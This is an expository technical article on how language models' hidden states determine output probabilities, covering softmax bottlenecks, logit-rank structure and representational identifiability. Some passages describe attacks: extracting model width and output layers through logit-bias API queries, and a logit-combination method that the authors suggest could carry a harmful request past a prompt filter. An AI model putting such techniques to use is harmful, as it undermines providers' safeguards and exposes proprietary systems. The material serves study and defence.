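# Formal links between internal representations and output distributions in neural networks

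## How a hidden state becomes a token probability, and what a theory must connect

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To get from the text to the probabilities, it computes vectors, long lists of numbers called its internal representations. Researchers use mathematics to study how tightly the representations and probabilities constrain each other, and why training produces the vectors it does. The subject overlaps with interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, and with the theory of how networks learn.

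The link between a hidden state and the output probabilities is mostly learned in training, not designed. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not know what mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The exception is the last step of the computation, whose form people chose. It is short and nearly the same in every model.

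### From text to the final hidden state

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. The network looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer has two blocks. For each position, the attention block computes a weighted mixture of information from that position and the positions before it. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

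Neither block overwrites the vector that came in. Each adds its result to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, unroll these additions into a single sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector the network looked up at the start. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. After the last layer, most models normalise the vector to a standard scale. The final hidden state h is the resulting list of D numbers at the position just before the token the model has to predict.

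### From the final hidden state to probabilities

The output layer holds one more vector of length D for every token in the vocabulary. These are the unembedding vectors w_y, and stacked as rows they form the unembedding matrix W. The inner product h·w_y is the logit of token y, its score before normalisation. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that they become positive numbers that sum to one:

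p(y|x) = exp(h·w_y) / Σ_j exp(h·w_j)

where x is the text so far and h depends on x. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the layers below, but the architectures that Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, consider all end in this way, with one linear map and a softmax. What follows from the formula alone therefore holds well beyond transformers.

The distribution depends only on differences between logits. The denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so log(p_j / p_k) = h·(w_j − w_k), and adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) contains a short proof that the logits are in this sense a redundant description of the distribution. The logits are also restricted, because D is usually much smaller than V (at most 4,096 against 49,152 in the models Godey and Artzi trained).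 As they note in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), some distributions over the vocabulary then cannot be produced by any h.

The residual stream is a sum and W acts linearly on it, so the logits are also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to assign each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention block) and each feed-forward block a share of a token's logit. This decomposition is exact if the scale factor of the final normalisation is held fixed. Probabilities do not decompose in the same way. A block that adds 1 to a token's logit can raise its probability by more than twenty percentage points or by almost nothing, depending on the other logits.

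A toy model makes the formula concrete. Let D = 2, let the vocabulary be the three tokens A, B and C, and take

h = (1, 0), w_A = (2, 0), w_B = (0, 1), w_C = (−1, 0).

The logits are 2, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 8.76, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

### The loss, and what its gradient compares

Pretraining shows the network a great deal of text and adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Call that token c. Written out with the softmax formula, the loss at one position is

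L = log Σ_j exp(h·w_j) − h·w_c

The gradient of L with respect to h is the direction in which a small change in h raises the loss fastest. Differentiating the second term gives w_c. Differentiating the first gives an average of all the unembedding vectors in which each vector's weight is its token's current probability. Dong and Chang (2025), in *From Projection to Prediction*, a paper on computing the loss with less memory, derive the same result by way of the logits:

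∂L/∂h = Σ_j p_j w_j − w_c

The gradient is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities, minus the unembedding vector of c, the token that came next. If the model already gives c almost all the probability, the two vectors are nearly equal and the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose the true next token in the toy model was B. The average unembedding vector is 0.84·(2, 0) + 0.11·(0, 1) + 0.04·(−1, 0), or about (1.65, 0.11). Subtracting w_B gives a gradient of about (1.65, −0.89). A gradient descent step of size 0.5 moves h against this gradient, from (1, 0) to about (0.18, 0.44).

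| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.04 | −0.18 | 0.22 |

The probability of B rises from 0.11 to 0.41 and the loss falls from 2.17 to 0.90. The last row shows that the probability of C also rises, fivefold, even though C is a wrong answer. This happens because w_C points exactly away from w_A, so any move of h away from A is a move towards C. If the step had acted on the logits directly, C's logit would have fallen. The arrangement of the unembedding vectors therefore determines which tokens' probabilities rise and fall together, which is one reason the geometry of W comes up so often in this subject.

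Real training never edits h itself. It changes W, and it passes the gradient at h backwards through the layers to change the weights that produced h. (Part of the error in the logits gets lost on the way to h, though that part still trains W, as *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) points out.)

The Jacobian is a matrix that lists how fast each number in an output vector changes with each number in the input vector. For the map from logits to probabilities, it is diag(p) − pp^T (*The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, 2026). Each probability changes with its own logit at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and with another token's logit at the rate −p_j p_k. These rates give reliable predictions only for small changes. In the toy model, the Jacobian at the starting point predicts that the step will raise B's probability to 0.31, but it actually rises to 0.41.

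One position in one text has one true next token, but the same context can recur with different continuations. If token j follows it with frequency q_j, the average gradient at h is Σ_j (p_j − q_j) w_j, and it vanishes when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. (With D much smaller than V it can also vanish when they do not.) The average loss is then a fixed amount that depends only on the data, plus the KL divergence

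KL(q‖p) = Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

This divergence measures how far the distribution p is from q, and it is zero only when they are equal. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to lowering this divergence. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q can change its value. Between the toy model's two distributions, it is 0.47 starting from the earlier one and 0.58 starting from the later one.

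### Concepts, probes and steering

The account so far gives a hidden state no meaning beyond the distribution it produces. Researchers in interpretability often also want to know what a hidden state represents, such as whether a vector in a middle layer encodes that the text is in French or that the speaker is lying.

To find out what information a hidden state contains, researchers usually train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some property of the input from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the vector, though the rest of the network may not use it. In activation steering, researchers test a hidden state's influence on the output by changing the state while the model runs, often by adding a fixed vector.

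Both practices rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. In Barez and colleagues' version, the inner product of a concept's direction φ with the hidden state h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. The survey takes the success of linear probes and steering as evidence for the weak form. It also lists a fair number of nonlinear representations, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

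Steering the final hidden state h by adding a vector v changes log(p_j / p_k) by v·(w_j − w_k), regardless of the value of h. In the toy model, adding (0, 1) raises the log-odds of B against either other token by exactly 1. Steering at an earlier layer has no such guaranteed effect, because the added vector must pass through nonlinear attention and feed-forward blocks, and the same vector can have different effects on different texts.

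### What a theory would have to answer

A network's internal states determine its outputs through the forward pass, which is the whole computation from tokens to probabilities. The forward pass is an exact formula that anyone with the weights can evaluate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses how unusual this is for a complex system, since researchers can record every weight, hidden state and gradient, and the obstacle to a theory is therefore complexity rather than opacity. But having the formula is still far from understanding it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording had a complete description of networks that recognise images, yet could not say how those networks tell a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

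Even very small networks can be hard to analyze. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 parameters and a forward pass that fits on three lines. It finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers identified what several of its neurons compute, but could not use this to estimate its accuracy well from the weights. The largest network in the family that they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

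A forward pass gives a network's output for one input. Sharkey and colleagues require more for understanding a network, which they define as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Such questions usually concern many inputs at once, and applying the exact formula to all of them takes a lot of computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 17 million or so possible inputs proves its exact accuracy (99.92% on average) and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. They proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with only about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, by using what they had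 learned about the parts of the network, chiefly that the order of the numbers hardly affects the result. A still shorter proof, of about 2^21 operations, guaranteed only 70%. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exhaustive method is infeasible even on texts four tokens long, because there are about 6 × 10^18 of them.

Random sampling is the standard way to estimate output probabilities, and it works well for common events but badly for rare ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC does not expect people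 to understand the explanations that make such shortcuts possible. An explanation may be as large and hard to understand as the network, provided an algorithm can use it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a success of this kind, though for untrained networks with random weights. "A form people can use" can therefore mean something a person can understand or something a program can calculate with, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

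**Do outputs determine internal states?** Two models can give identical probabilities on every text and still have different hidden states. In the toy model, doubling the first coordinate of h and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves every logit unchanged. More generally, one can apply any invertible linear map to the hidden states and undo it in W. It remains open whether the hidden states can differ in other ways, and whether the possible differences stay small when two models agree only approximately, as real ones do. If equal behaviour forces nearly equal representations, a direction that researchers find in one model should have a counterpart in any other that predicts equally well. Otherwise, the direction may be an accident of one training run.

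**Does the training rule explain why these states arise?** The gradient formula gives the direction of each correction to h, but training makes an enormous number of corrections to weights that all contexts share, and no one can tell from the rule alone what network will result. Studying the rule may still help. Lillicrap and Kording observe that the code that defines and trains an image recogniser takes fewer than a hundred lines, and they think such rules are much easier to understand than the millions of weights that result. Simon and colleagues believe that a theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging and would make quantitative predictions about both hidden representations and performance. They expect it to deal mostly in coarse statistics, much as physics describes a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory might predict the overall geometry of a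 model's hidden states from the statistics of its training text without predicting the vector for any particular sentence. The demanding test is to make the prediction before anyone looks inside the network, because it is much easier to find a reason for a pattern once the pattern is known.

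## The rank of the logit table: what the output layer fixes exactly

Picture a table with one row for every context and one column for every token, with the model's logits in the cells. For a real model it would have billions of rows and tens of thousands of columns, but it has much less freedom than its size suggests. Each cell is an inner product h·w_y, so the table L is the product of two thin ones:

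L = H Wᵀ

Each row of H is one final hidden state h. The corresponding row of L is a weighted sum of the D rows of Wᵀ, and the weights are the D numbers in h. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all its rows, so the rank of L is at most D. This bound holds for any training data and any layers below.

Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the log of each row's softmax denominator from every entry in that row. Godey and Artzi show that this can raise the rank to D + 1 but no higher.

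Removing the second coordinate from the toy model illustrates the restriction. D is then 1, and the unembedding vectors of A, B and C are the single numbers 2, 0 and −1. The logits are 2h, 0 and −h, so the probabilities always satisfy p_A/p_B = (p_B/p_C)². No value of h gives A and C a probability of 0.4 each and B 0.2, because the left side would be 2 and the right side 0.25. B can also never be the most probable token, since its probability exceeds A's only when h is negative and C's only when h is positive. Restoring the second coordinate removes both limits, because three tokens have only two independent log-ratios and two coordinates are enough to set them.

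### How much the limit rules out

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) applied this algebra to language modelling in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Let A be the table of true log-probabilities. Adding a constant to a row of logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a model is right in every context only if its logits equal A up to a constant added to each row. Adding these constants changes the rank by at most one. So if D is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. Whether it applies to a language model depends on the rank of A, which Yang and colleagues hypothesised is high for natural text. The theorem gives no lower bound on the size of the error.

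Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the correct top token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size V. If the unembedding vectors are distinct points on the unit circle, and h points along w_y with length α, then the logit of y is α and every other token's logit is α times a cosine smaller than 1. Token y is therefore the most likely token whenever α > 0. Its probability rises continuously from 1/V at α = 0 towards 1 as α grows. Since the top token's probability is always at least 1/V, some α matches it to any precision.

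I would not build a model this way, and nobody does.

With 50,000 tokens spaced evenly round the circle, the inner product of two neighbours differs from 1 by about 8 × 10⁻⁹, a difference that 32-bit arithmetic rounds away. h would need a length of about 370 million to give one token a probability of 0.9. The next most likely tokens are always y's neighbours on the circle, so the construction offers no control over which token is second most likely.

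Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result to the top m tokens. Because h has D adjustable numbers, it can set the log-ratios among up to D + 1 tokens, provided their unembedding vectors are in general position. But the same h also sets the logits of all the other tokens, which must stay low. Basri and Jacobs prove that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices agree. They also derive upper bounds on how many probabilities any matrix can specify, so the bottleneck remains, though it mainly constrains the long tail of unlikely tokens.

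Whether natural text runs into the rank limit is an empirical question. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted a logit table to those frequencies, adjusting each context's vector freely instead of computing it with a network. The table had rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. It matched the frequencies far more closely than even the largest fully trained Pythia models did, so the rank limit cannot account for most of the gap between model and data for these contexts.

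That counts against Yang and colleagues' hypothesis, but 84,000 contexts are few beside the roughly 300 billion predictions in a Pythia training run, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would survive many more. Many of the longer contexts probably also have one dominant continuation, which is the case that takes the fewest dimensions. *Copy-Paste Language Models* still describes the bottleneck as partly impeding expressivity in practice, and credits that finding to earlier work, including Yang and colleagues' paper. (The bottleneck also limits the gradients that reach the hidden states, as Godey and Artzi found, but that is a separate problem.)

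### Recovering the width and the last layer from outputs

The rank limit also lets an outsider estimate a model's width, D. As they collect logits for more prompts, the rank of the table stops growing at D. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank in practice, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used singular values, which measure how much of a table lies along each of its independent directions. They took the width to be the point where these values drop most sharply. On five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they traced the discrepancy to the model's hidden states, which effectively occupy only 757 dimensions.

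The same calculation splits the table into two factors, which are H and W up to an unknown invertible D × D matrix. Logits alone cannot resolve this ambiguity, because W can undo any invertible map applied to H. The outsider still obtains the final hidden state for every prompt in a coordinate system that all the prompts share. Someone who sees only probabilities faces one more ambiguity in W, because adding the same vector to every w_y shifts all the logits in a row equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

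Commercial providers did not return full rows of logits, but OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens pushes them into the top five beside a reference token. Subtracting the known bias gives the true logit differences, and repeating this across the vocabulary yields a whole row. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for its model ada and 2,048 for babbage, and extracted their output matrices for about $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

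Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The algebra doesn't imply a width of 4,096, but they guessed that value because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank.

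Once someone knows the D-dimensional space, the log-probabilities of about D tokens determine all the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the number of queries needed to get a full distribution from at least 20,000 to about 800. The space also identifies the model. They found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model did not fit the space of the checkpoint before or after it. An auditor could therefore detect an unannounced change to the output layer.

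OpenAI and Google responded to the 2024 work by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, because the layers below are nonlinear. Later work found a tighter constraint on the outputs. The final normalisation restricts the length of the hidden state, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid within the D-dimensional space. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes this ellipsoid as a signature that is hard to fake, though not cryptographically secure. Checking it requires log-probabilities, which OpenAI was the only major provider to offer at the time, and only for a few models.

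Access seems to have widened since. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) write in *What do your logits know?* that many interfaces to frontier models expose the top 20 logits. To study what logits reveal about the input, they asked three open vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and trained probes on the logits of the one-word answer. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little except what affected the answer, such as noise in the image. A larger set of top logits also revealed the object's material and size, which the question had not mentioned, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

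### Tables of whole continuations

The discussion so far concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a larger table. Its rows are still contexts, which they call histories. Each column is now a pair made up of a future, which is a stretch of text that might follow the history, and a token that might come after that future. Each cell holds the token's logit given the history followed by the future. With enough futures, a row contains enough information to compute the probability of any continuation up to a given length.

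The output layer puts almost no limit on this table's rank. The columns for any single future form an ordinary next-token table of rank at most D, but n such blocks side by side can have a rank as high as nD. With 10,000 histories and a width of 2,048, five futures give a bound of 10,240, which exceeds the number of rows. The network computes a new hidden state for every pairing of history and future, and the architecture doesn't require those states to follow a common linear pattern.

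The singular values of trained models' logit tables nevertheless roughly follow a power law. Golowich and colleagues tested five models with one to seven billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They built tables from up to about 10,000 histories and as many futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In each model, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between 0.54 and 0.57 on text from Wikipedia. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the best low-rank approximation also fell roughly as a power of the rank. Both curves kept their shape when they shrank the table by a factor of up to 16.

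The exponent α matters because 1/2 is a threshold. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is proportional to the sum of i^(−2α) over all i above r. If α is greater than 1/2, that sum stays finite as the table grows, so a fixed rank is enough for a given relative accuracy. If α is less than 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the table's size. Golowich and colleagues expect the measured exponents to persist in tables far too large to compute.

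A fixed rank need not be small, however. At α = 0.536, the value for the largest model, the sum converges very slowly. If the power law held for an unlimited table, capturing half of the table's squared size would take a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would take a rank in the tens of trillions. These figures leave out the largest singular value, which the fit excludes. The exponents are also close enough to 1/2 that a modest drift at larger sizes would reverse the conclusion.

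The evidence that training produces the pattern is stronger. In OLMo-1b, whose developers released its training checkpoints, α was only 0.374 before training. The error of a low-rank approximation fell sharply early in pretraining and then rose slowly towards its final value, for reasons Golowich and colleagues do not know.

If the table has low rank, some histories' rows are approximately weighted sums of others. These relationships largely persisted when the researchers replaced the futures with shuffled, meaningless tokens, and to some extent they carried over from one model to another. The researchers then used these relationships to generate a reply to a prompt without showing the model that prompt. They wrote the prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. At each step, they appended the reply so far to each of the other prompts, collected OLMo-1b's logits, summed them with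 the fixed weights, and sampled the next token from the softmax of the sum.

The experiment used 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five 15-token replies generated for each. The other prompts were ordinary Wikipedia text in one version and shuffled nonsense in another. The table gives the KL divergence from OLMo-1b's real predictions, summed over the 15 tokens, along with three comparisons.

| Method | Ordinary text | Nonsense |
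|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other prompts' logits | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| The same, with weights fitted to next-token logits only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| Earlier checkpoint of OLMo-1b, given the real prompt | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| OLMo-1b, given only a short piece of the prompt | 17.77 | 17.56 |

Even with nonsense prompts, the weighted sum was closer to the finished model than an earlier checkpoint that was given the real prompt. The guaranteed structure of the next-token table does not explain this success, because weights fitted to that table alone did much worse (second row). One important limitation is that the researchers queried OLMo-1b on the target prompt, followed by various futures, to find the weights. Only the generation step avoided that prompt. They expect that one could fit the weights on a different model, which might let an attacker get a harmful request past a prompt filter, but they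 have not tested this.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that the extended table has rank at most d, wherever one divides the text into history and future, if and only if a simple model can produce the same distribution. That model keeps a state of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and applies a linear map and a softmax to predict the next token. The state summarizes all the information about the past needed to predict the future, as a belief state does for a source with known hidden states. Someone who can query the logits of such a model could efficiently learn a close copy of its whole distribution, whereas Carlini and colleagues could recover only the last layer of a real model. The proof does not cover real language models, which satisfy the rank condition only approximately.

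## Theorems on whether equal outputs imply equal representations

Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct a model's final hidden states from its logits only up to an unknown invertible matrix. The same ambiguity applies to two models with identical outputs. Each model's hidden states and unembedding vectors factor the same logit table into matrices of width D, and if both models use all D dimensions, these factorizations can differ only by an invertible D × D matrix. This is the linear identifiability theorem. It holds whatever layers lie below the output layer, so one model could be a transformer and the other not. But it requires the outputs to agree exactly, which separately trained models never do, and close agreement constrains the representations much less.

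### When two models agree exactly

Let h(x) and w_y be the hidden states and unembedding vectors of one model, and h′(x) and w′_y those of another with the same width and vocabulary. Suppose that both give every token the same probability in every context, and that the first meets a requirement called the diversity condition. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every context x and token y,

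h(x) = A h′(x) and w_y − w_0 = A⁻ᵀ(w′_y − w′_0)

Here w_0 is the unembedding vector of an arbitrary reference token, and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The second equation uses differences because adding the same vector to every w_y leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The diversity condition requires the hidden states to span all D dimensions, and the differences w_y − w_0 to do the same. The second requirement needs at least D + 1 tokens, and language models have many times more. The toy model with tokens A, B and C meets the second requirement because its differences from w_A, (−2, 1) and (−3, 0), span both dimensions. If w_B were (1, 0), every difference would lie along the first axis. The second coordinate of h would then not affect any probability, so the outputs could not constrain it.

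Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) regard the condition as mild in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, because random initial weights and noisy updates almost never produce exactly dependent vectors. But near failures do happen. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden states effectively leave 11 dimensions unused, so the parts of the unembedding vectors along those dimensions have almost no effect on any logit.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma published a version of the theorem in 2021. The proof that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give comes down to four steps:

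1. Take the log of each model's probability for token y and subtract the log of its probability for the reference token. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves h(x)·(w_y − w_0) = h′(x)·(w′_y − w′_0).
2. Pick D tokens whose differences are linearly independent in the first model. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix U, and the second model's differences for the same tokens as the rows of U′. Then U h(x) = U′ h′(x). Since U is invertible, h(x) = A h′(x) with A = U⁻¹U′, and this A is the same for every context.
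3. By the diversity condition, D contexts have linearly independent hidden states in the first model. A matrix that lost a dimension could not produce them, so A is invertible.
4. Put h = A h′ back into the first equation. It now holds for a set of vectors h′(x) that span the whole space, which forces Aᵀ(w_y − w_0) = w′_y − w′_0. Multiplying by A⁻ᵀ gives the result.

### What the theorem leaves free

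The matrix A can greatly change the angles and distances between hidden states without changing any logit. For example, A = diag(1, 10) multiplies the second coordinate of every hidden state by ten, and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten keeps the logits the same. The hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Nearest neighbours can also change. The hidden state (0, 1) starts out half as far from the origin as (2, 0) and ends up five times as far.

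Cosines, lengths and distances between final hidden states are therefore not determined by the outputs, at least on the theorem's terms. Facts that every invertible linear map preserves are: whether one state is a given weighted sum of others, how many dimensions a group of states spans, and whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. A linear probe that works on one model has an equally accurate counterpart on the other. (The causal inner product is an attempt to recover a meaningful angle by deriving it from the unembedding vectors.)

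Some of these changes are possible in real transformers. Their final normalisation typically brings each vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and one can move the scales into W without changing the logits. But the fixed length rules out other changes. If one compares two such models just before the learned scales, where all vectors have the same length, A must preserve the length of every hidden state. When the hidden states are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do that, so the outputs would determine the angles between hidden states at that point. Nielsen and colleagues treat h as an arbitrary function of the input, so their theorem does not use this restriction.

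Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims for this reason. Each version needs a rule for which changes of coordinates leave a representation "the same". The more changes the rule allows, the fewer properties belong to the representation. They compare three common choices:

| Changes that leave the representation "the same" | Properties that survive |
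|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Points on a common line, dimensions of subspaces and how they intersect |
| Similarity: rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, plus a shift | The above, and angles |
| Isometry: rotation, reflection, plus a shift | The above, and lengths and distances |

The identifiability theorem allows everything in the first row except the shift, because adding a vector to every h would change some logits more than others.

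Probes and steering vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the hidden states are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe's weights are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, as unembedding vectors are. Suppose a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1). Under A = diag(1, 10), the steering vector becomes (1, 10) and the probe becomes (1, 0.1). Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.20, but their inner product is still 2, so adding the steering vector raises the probe's output by the same amount as before. A high cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that they correspond to the same feature.

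One example Yao and colleagues give is a study by Arditi and colleagues of the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Arditi's team added a vector to the hidden states in one intervention and removed the whole line along which that vector lies in another, so the vector's length mattered only in the first. Both interventions worked, and Arditi's team counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both interventions but object that they concern different mathematical objects.

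The architecture sometimes determines which changes to representations one has to allow. An attention block compares two kinds of vector, queries and keys, through their inner products. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and compensating in the keys leaves every output unchanged. Some models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which narrows the choice of matrix. Two sets of weights can therefore compute the same function but give different angles between the same two queries. This change does not affect the residual stream.

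### Models that agree only approximately

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while their hidden states remain far from any linear relation.

A small version of their construction needs only two dimensions and four labels. In the first model, the unembedding vectors of labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. The hidden state for each input is a unit vector pointing in the same direction as the correct label's unembedding vector. The second model is the same except that the directions for labels 2 and 3 are swapped, for both unembedding vectors and hidden states. No linear map turns one set of hidden states into the other. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, but the hidden states for labels 1 and 3 are opposite in the first model and at right angles in the second.

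For an input whose correct label is 1, both models give that label a logit of ρ. The first model gives label 2 a logit of 0 and label 3 a logit of −ρ, and the second swaps these two logits. The models disagree only about which wrong label is more likely. KL divergence weights the disagreement on each label by that label's probability. As ρ grows, the combined probability of the wrong labels shrinks roughly as e^(−ρ), while the disagreement grows only in proportion to ρ. The divergence is 0.13 at ρ = 3 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10, although the hidden states are the same at both values of ρ.

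Nielsen and colleagues simulated a larger pair of this kind. They measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other. As the unembedding vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001. If every input has a single correct label, both models in such a pair can also come arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss.

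The same mechanism applies to text, but less extremely, because many contexts have several plausible next tokens, and a model that fits them cannot give one token nearly all the probability. Determining the hidden state h takes D independent log-ratios. D is often several thousand, but few contexts have thousands of plausible next tokens. Much of h therefore affects only the probabilities of tokens that hardly ever occur, which have almost no weight in the KL divergence.

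Evidence from trained networks is suggestive. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Automobiles and trucks were neighbours in all ten models, but airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their output distributions was large, about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that models with nearly equal performance can have different representations, but it does not test the theorem's case of near-zero divergence.

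#### Distances that do give a guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance between output distributions that does limit how much the representations can differ. Their log-likelihood variance distance compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. For each token, each model's log-probabilities are divided by the standard deviation, across inputs, of that model's log-ratio between the token and the reference token. The next step is to compute the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities. A similar calculation measures variation across tokens for a chosen set of inputs. The distance is the maximum of all these standard deviations and two further terms, which make it a proper metric and have a tiny weight in the experiments.

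If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Dε, where D is the dimension of the representation. This dissimilarity is 0 for equivalent models and never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2D). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00012 for a width of 4,096, so the bound is useful at the width of a language model only if the output distributions agree extremely closely. The two CIFAR-10 models were 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

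Wider networks seem to learn more similar distributions and representations. In a second experiment, the same team trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle. They used hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons, with 20 random seeds for each width, and kept only models with accuracy above 90%. With six labels, 16 models passed at width 16 and all 20 at width 256. As width increased, both the distance between the models' distributions and the dissimilarity of their representations fell on average, and both varied less from pair to pair. The representations again had two dimensions, and only the layers below them became wider.

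A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance, the root mean square, over inputs, of the length of the difference between the two models' centred logit vectors. Centring shifts each vector so that its logits sum to zero. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, though the guarantee is weak if some direction of the hidden states barely changes the logits. In the four-label example, the squared logit distance is 2ρ², so it rises from 18 to 200 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

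KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability drops below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, and even at that value the factor is about 23 million. Real models give their least likely tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor larger. The follow-up also proves that the dependence on τ cannot be improved, except possibly by logarithmic factors.

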